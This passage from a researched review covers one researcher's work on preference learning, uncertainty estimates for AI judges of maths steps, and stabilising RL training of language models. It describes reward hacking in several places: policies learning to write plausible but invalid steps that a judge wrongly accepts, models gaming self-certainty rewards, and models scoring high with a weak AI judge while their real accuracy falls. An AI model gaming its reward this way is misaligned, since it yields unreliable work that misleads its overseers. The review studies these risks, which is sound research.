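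*ActiveUltraFeedback*, published at ICML in 2026, gives less support for selecting data by uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and the selection method chooses which two to compare. A language model labels the pair by rating the answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. The researchers used each method's dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

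| Selection method | What it looks for | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two answers likely to be good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One good answer and one bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

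InfoMax is the method closest to BAL-PM's U. It did clearly worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its lead of 0.019 for reward models was just under the 0.02 the researchers treat as significant. Methods that look for a large gap in quality did best on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way, the fine-tuned model beat one trained on 60,000 chosen at random.

Every method in this test used the same prompts, with one comparison for each, so H could not have improved the choice of prompts. The test therefore does not show that BAL-PM would have failed too. *ActiveUltraFeedback* leaves prompt selection to future work. It also interprets the strong result for random choice in reward modelling as a sign that variety matters more there than a gap in quality, which fits BAL-PM's reasoning.

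The results show that the best comparisons for learning what people prefer may not be the best for training a language model directly. A pair with one obviously better answer gets a low BALD score, but DPO can still use it because it gives the language model a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. The evidence for BAL-PM covers only learning what people prefer.

Results for the rule that Oh and colleagues tested also suggest caution about early successes. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rule and reported faster learning and better final performance with DPO. Two years later, with newer models, that advantage had almost disappeared, even when models from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels.

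It isn't always clear that researchers are testing the same method. Muldrew and colleagues choose pairs by how certain the model is about the preference. Oh and colleagues interpret this as favouring pairs with the largest gap in reward, as do Shen and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026), which combines human and AI labels, also attributes one of its baselines to Muldrew and colleagues, but that baseline picks the pairs with the smallest gap. *CoAct*'s four baselines do not include BAL-PM either.

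The evidence for BAL-PM is experimental. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a selection rule with a theoretical guarantee on how many labels the learner will need, depending on how hard the problem is, and describes this as the first such guarantee for this kind of preference learning.

### Choosing maths problems

In *Learn More with Less* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), Yi, Hu and colleagues tested active learning in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's final answer to a problem is correct. The learner chooses which maths problems to train on, and a label is the correct answer to a problem.

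In a first experiment, a small model trained on a randomly chosen tenth of the problems in the MATH dataset answered 31.0% of the test questions correctly. It scored between 30.4% and 31.1% when standard active-learning methods chose the tenth, and 33.2% when it trained on all the problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a random 30% of the problems scored 70.8%. Training on the problems it was most uncertain about gave 71.0% or 70.3%, depending on the measure of uncertainty, and a method that spreads its choices across the embedding space gave 70.5%.

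Those methods chose all their problems before training began. When the program chose from each batch during training, the same two uncertainty measures beat random choice, reaching 72.1% and 71.8% against 68.2%. The paper's claim that classic active learning fails to beat random selection therefore applies to choosing in advance. BAL-PM updates its choices as labels arrive, so it is more like the version that chose during training.

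The comparison can't go much further because BAL-PM's small networks learn from fixed labels, whereas Yi and colleagues trained a whole language model by RL. They attribute the failure to a problem specific to that setting. When the model happens to produce a correct answer to which it had assigned a very low probability, the resulting update is large and can destabilise training. They also tested uncertainty and variety only separately, not together.

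Their own method favours problems on which the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong. Training on 30% of the problems, selected this way, came close to the result of training on all of them. But the selection depends on whether the model's answers are correct, so every candidate problem must already have a label. The method can save training time, but as described it doesn't save the cost of writing the correct answers, and saving that cost was part of the motivation.

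### What is a human label worth now?

AI models supplied the labels in most of these later tests. Muldrew and colleagues had already treated AI labellers as an alternative to people in 2024. If a language model can label 92,858 comparisons cheaply, a developer may prefer to label them all and skip the selection. BAL-PM would then be worth using only if training on fewer comparisons saved enough computation.

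Cheap labels can make a model worse, though. Oh and colleagues trained language models using an older, weaker AI judge. The models often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over ten percentage points. More labels from the same judge wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they would have repeated its mistakes. Finding an AI judge's mistakes requires human judgements, which are still expensive in specialist fields and in languages with little data.

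BAL-PM is one of the few methods here whose evidence comes from human labels, with their noise and disagreement, so it is a reasonable candidate for choosing which comparisons people should see when an AI judge labels the rest. Its ensemble would have to estimate where the AI judge and people are likely to disagree, which is not what it estimates now. A developer could train the ensemble on comparisons that both had labelled.

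## How has he used uncertainty and data selection since BAL-PM?

Melo's two main projects on language models since BAL-PM each continue only one of its two parts, uncertainty estimation and data selection. CoT Entropy (February 2025), which he co-wrote, estimates the uncertainty of an AI judge's verdicts. Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), which he led and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, selects training data without estimating uncertainty in the Bayesian sense.

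### Judging a solution step by step

When developers train a language model on maths problems, the simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This outcome reward is hard to cheat because a program can check the answer. But as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, it doesn't show which steps helped. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also receives the full reward.

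A process reward model scores every step instead, usually by estimating the probability that it is correct. The feedback is more detailed, but it comes from a learned model, which makes reward hacking possible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the reward model scores plausible-looking steps higher than valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

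In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell when such a judge is likely to be wrong. Their judge was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a language model specialised in maths. They prompted it to write a short critique of each step in a solution, then answer "yes" or "no" to whether the step contains an error.

The "CoT" in CoT Entropy stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. To calculate CoT Entropy, the program has the judge write ten critiques of the same step, with enough randomness that they differ. It records the probability that the judge gives to "yes" after each critique, averages the ten probabilities, and takes the entropy of the average, using the same function h that BALD applies to an ensemble's average prediction.

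In a made-up example, steps A and B each receive eight critiques that end in "no" and two that end in "yes". The judge is nearly certain after each critique of step A but hesitant after each critique of step B.

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error after each "no" critique | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Probability of an error after each "yes" critique | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average probability of an error | 0.23 | 0.44 |
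| CoT Entropy (total uncertainty) | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the single critiques (aleatoric part) | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Difference (epistemic part) | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Counting only the verdicts would give both steps an entropy of 0.50. The probabilities also show that the judge is less sure about step B. Ye and colleagues also tested the simple count and found it worse at identifying the judge's mistakes.

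### How well it finds the judge's mistakes

The test used 150 maths problems from PRM800K, a dataset of GPT-4's solutions in which people labelled each step. The solutions had 1,152 steps, 129 of which contained errors. The judge gave one main verdict on each step, with little randomness. Ye and colleagues checked whether CoT Entropy was higher where that verdict was wrong.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. CoT Entropy scored 0.680, and the best competing method, which measures how much the critiques differ in meaning, scored 0.661. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.017 and 0.029, so the lead is small. Another competing method, P(True), prompts the judge to rate its own verdict. It scored 0.329, which is worse than guessing, but reversing its ranking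 would give 0.671, almost as good as CoT Entropy.

The judge was weak. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real errors it flagged with the share of its flags that were right, was only 0.400 out of 1. Its accuracy was 77.4%, whereas marking every step as correct would have scored about 89%. These figures imply that it caught about 87 of the 129 errors and wrongly flagged around 220 correct steps.

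Discarding the least certain verdicts, as measured by CoT Entropy, gave an F1 of about 0.50, averaged over cut-offs that keep between 30% and 100% of the verdicts. Discarding verdicts at random gave 0.40. But CoT Entropy can't reveal a mistake that all ten critiques share, because their agreement makes the entropy low. These confident mistakes are also the ones a policy could exploit most easily.

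### Why total uncertainty works here

In BAL-PM's experiments, epistemic uncertainty was a better guide than total uncertainty. Ye and colleagues found the reverse, and the table shows why. The judge's likely verdict on both steps is "no error". If its average probabilities are accurate, that verdict is wrong 23% of the time for step A and 44% for step B. Someone looking for wrong verdicts would do better to check step B first, whatever the cause of the doubt, and total uncertainty ranks it first.

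Step A ranks first by epistemic uncertainty. It is the better choice when selecting what to label, as BAL-PM does, because a label would show which of two confident lines of reasoning was right.

In the test, epistemic uncertainty was almost as good as total uncertainty and better than aleatoric uncertainty. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes they could identify came from gaps in the judge's knowledge. However, they calculated epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between critiques by a single model, while BAL-PM uses separately trained networks. One model's critiques can disagree because its reasoning is erratic, even on a subject that was common in its training data.

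### Did it lead to a defence against reward hacking?

Ye and colleagues left it to future work to use CoT Entropy against reward hacking and in searching for better answers. As of November 2026, OATML's list of Melo's publications contains no paper that tests CoT Entropy against reward hacking, but it does include a related paper on search that he co-wrote, *Partial Reasoning in Language Models*. The paper's method, PREGU, stops a model when the entropy of its next-word prediction passes a threshold, then searches for a better continuation. In tests with three models, PREGU matched or beat the search method it builds on.

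Other researchers have also worked on using uncertainty against reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards, so that training can lower the reward where the prediction is uncertain. A developer could similarly use CoT Entropy to give less credit for steps on which the critiques disagree.

A model can also learn to hack an uncertainty estimate. *Know When to Explore* (2025) rewarded a model partly according to its own certainty, and early experiments showed that this signal was prone to reward hacking. The researchers had to rescale it so that it wouldn't reward extreme probabilities. Hacking is harder when the certainty comes from a separate judge, because the policy doesn't directly control the judge's probabilities. But the policy could still learn to write steps that the judge confidently and wrongly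 accepts.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

CAPO deals with the stage at which RL changes the language model itself. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, have the model generate answers and then move its weights in the direction given by the average of

A ∇log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave token a (a word or piece of a word) after the text s, and A is the token's advantage, as in PPO. The gradient ∇log π points in the direction of the weight change that raises that probability fastest.

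In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same problem. GRPO estimates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.58.

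PPO normally trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the policy usually does. GRPO needs less computation because it omits the critic. *Learning Without Critics?*, another paper that Melo co-wrote, compares the two on classic RL tasks. According to the abstract on the OATML page, methods without a critic did worse than PPO except on short tasks such as balancing a pole.

A gradient is reliable only for small steps, and oversized updates are as dangerous here as they were for the simulated robots. They can cause a policy collapse, in which accuracy falls below its level before training and the model stops learning. Developers usually guard against this with small steps and large batches, so they must generate many answers for each small improvement.

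### How CAPO chooses tokens

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, propose predicting the effect of an update before making it. For each token, CAPO calculates the change Δ that the token would cause in the weights on its own. It then estimates two effects:

change in expected reward ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

change in policy ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

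The gradient g is the slope of the expected reward, and the Hessian H describes how that slope changes as the model's weights change. The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The second formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CAPO needs both formulas because an update can change the model's behaviour a lot while barely changing the expected reward.

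For a model with 7 billion weights, H and F would each have 7 billion rows and columns. CAPO therefore limits the calculation to the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score for each possible next token. The gradient there is easy to calculate because it is the internal representation multiplied by the advantage and by the prediction error. The error is 1 minus the probability for the token the model chose, and 0 minus the probability for every other token.

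Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the model picks the likely token, the errors are 0.1 and −0.1. If it picks the unlikely one, they are 0.9 and −0.9, so the update is nine times as large for an advantage of the same size. For a plain gradient step, CAPO's estimate of the change in policy grows with the fourth power of the error, so it is 6,561 times as large. Rare tokens are therefore the most likely to exceed the limits. This fits Yi and colleagues' explanation that very unlikely answers caused the instability in their maths experiments.

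In the main experiments, CAPO drops a token if its predicted change in expected reward is outside ±0.01 or its predicted change in policy is above 0.0001. The remaining tokens update the whole model as usual. The extra calculation takes about 3% of the training time.

CAPO selects data by estimating what an update would do to the model and removing the tokens that would change it most. It does not estimate Bayesian uncertainty, because it has no set of plausible models whose predictions could disagree. Its selection also works in the opposite direction from that of BAL-PM, which picks the comparisons the model would learn most from.

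### What lies behind the 30-fold saving

Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with five random seeds. CAPO needed about a thirtieth as many generated answers as standard GRPO on MATH, and about a ninth as many on the average of eight maths and science benchmarks. It dropped at most about 8% of tokens early in training and fewer than 2% later.

The standard GRPO run used cautious settings, with 1,152 answers per update. CAPO used more aggressive ones, with 96 answers per update and a learning rate five times as high. GRPO and two related methods, Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE, also learned faster with the aggressive settings, but then collapsed. Much of the reduction in answers therefore comes from the settings, and CAPO makes them safe to use. Adding its token selection to Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented their collapse.

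More familiar remedies worked less well. PPO's usual clipping setting did not prevent collapse when the researchers reused each batch for several updates, and tighter clipping reduced accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the original model stabilised training only when it was strong enough to hold back learning.

CAPO's predictions are rough. For single tokens, the rank correlation between predicted and measured policy changes was 0.62 during GRPO training and 0.46 during CAPO training. Melo and colleagues argue that the predictions only need to rank updates correctly, because a developer can adjust the limits to the predictions' scale. But the limits then need tuning, and the best limit on policy change differed a hundredfold between the three methods they tried.

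All the training runs used one Qwen2.5-Math model. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong, while Llama and OLMo models do not. Training may therefore partly bring out skills the model already has. The comparison between CAPO and GRPO is still fair because both started from the same model, but the saving could be different for a model that has to learn more from the rewards.

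Melo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, every CAPO update improves the policy. The expected reward rises by at least ω − C√δ, where ω depends on the minimum gain required of each accepted token, δ is the limit on the change in policy, and C grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The theorem assumes that CAPO uses the true changes in reward and policy, but the method only approximates them.

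The experiments also depart from the theorem by accepting small predicted losses. The theorem requires a predicted gain above a positive threshold, but the version tested accepts any value between −0.01 and 0.01. The bound is also very loose, so the case for CAPO rests on the experiments. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens and δ at 0.0001, C√δ is about 8,600 times the theorem's cap on a token's advantage, whereas accuracy can't change by more than 1.

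### Learning without forgetting

Melo returned to Bayesian methods in a paper on continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. An existing approach, variational continual learning, keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights and penalises large changes from the distribution after the previous task. Each distribution is an approximation, so errors accumulate. In *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) compare the new distribution with several earlier ones, which limits the influence of any one poor approximation. After ten tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, their best version averaged 89% accuracy, against 78% for the original approach and 81% for a variant that, like theirs, reuses some old examples. They tested it only on image classification. The paper, which appeared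 at NeurIPS in 2025, cites safety-critical applications as one reason to want models that can represent uncertainty.

### What he has written about safety

Melo's OATML page lists "safe" among the qualities he wants in agents, but it has no talk or essay by him on AI safety. He is more specific in co-authored papers. In BAL-PM's impact statement, he, Tigas, Abate and Gal estimate that the method could save hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of labelling. They expect this to speed up training on human preferences and potentially lead to better-aligned and safer models. Any safety benefit depends on how developers use the savings, since cheaper labels also make it easier to build more capable products.

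*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, including Melo, 2025) studies what happens when people publish the model outputs they like and developers train the next model on them. The researchers simulated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. A program kept only the valid solutions, and the researchers trained the next generation on those. After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled for two kinds of puzzle and increased fivefold for the third.

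In the block-stacking domain, the original model solved 52 of 1,000 puzzles, while the fifth generation solved 154 with filtering and 79 without it. Each generation attempted the same puzzles that had supplied its training data, so some of the gain may come from remembering solutions. But later generations also found much longer plans than the original model had.

Corrêa and colleagues prove that this process is a form of RL. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each answer's ∇log π by its reward. If the reward is 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest, the invalid answers add nothing to the update, which then points in the same direction as ordinary training on the valid ones.

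When users do the filtering, their choices therefore act as an implicit reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward could work against a model's safety training and that biases in the filtering could build up over generations. They tested neither possibility. Their filter was a program that recognised valid plans, whereas people may also share an answer because it is flattering or entertaining. The researchers say studying these implicit rewards should be a top priority.
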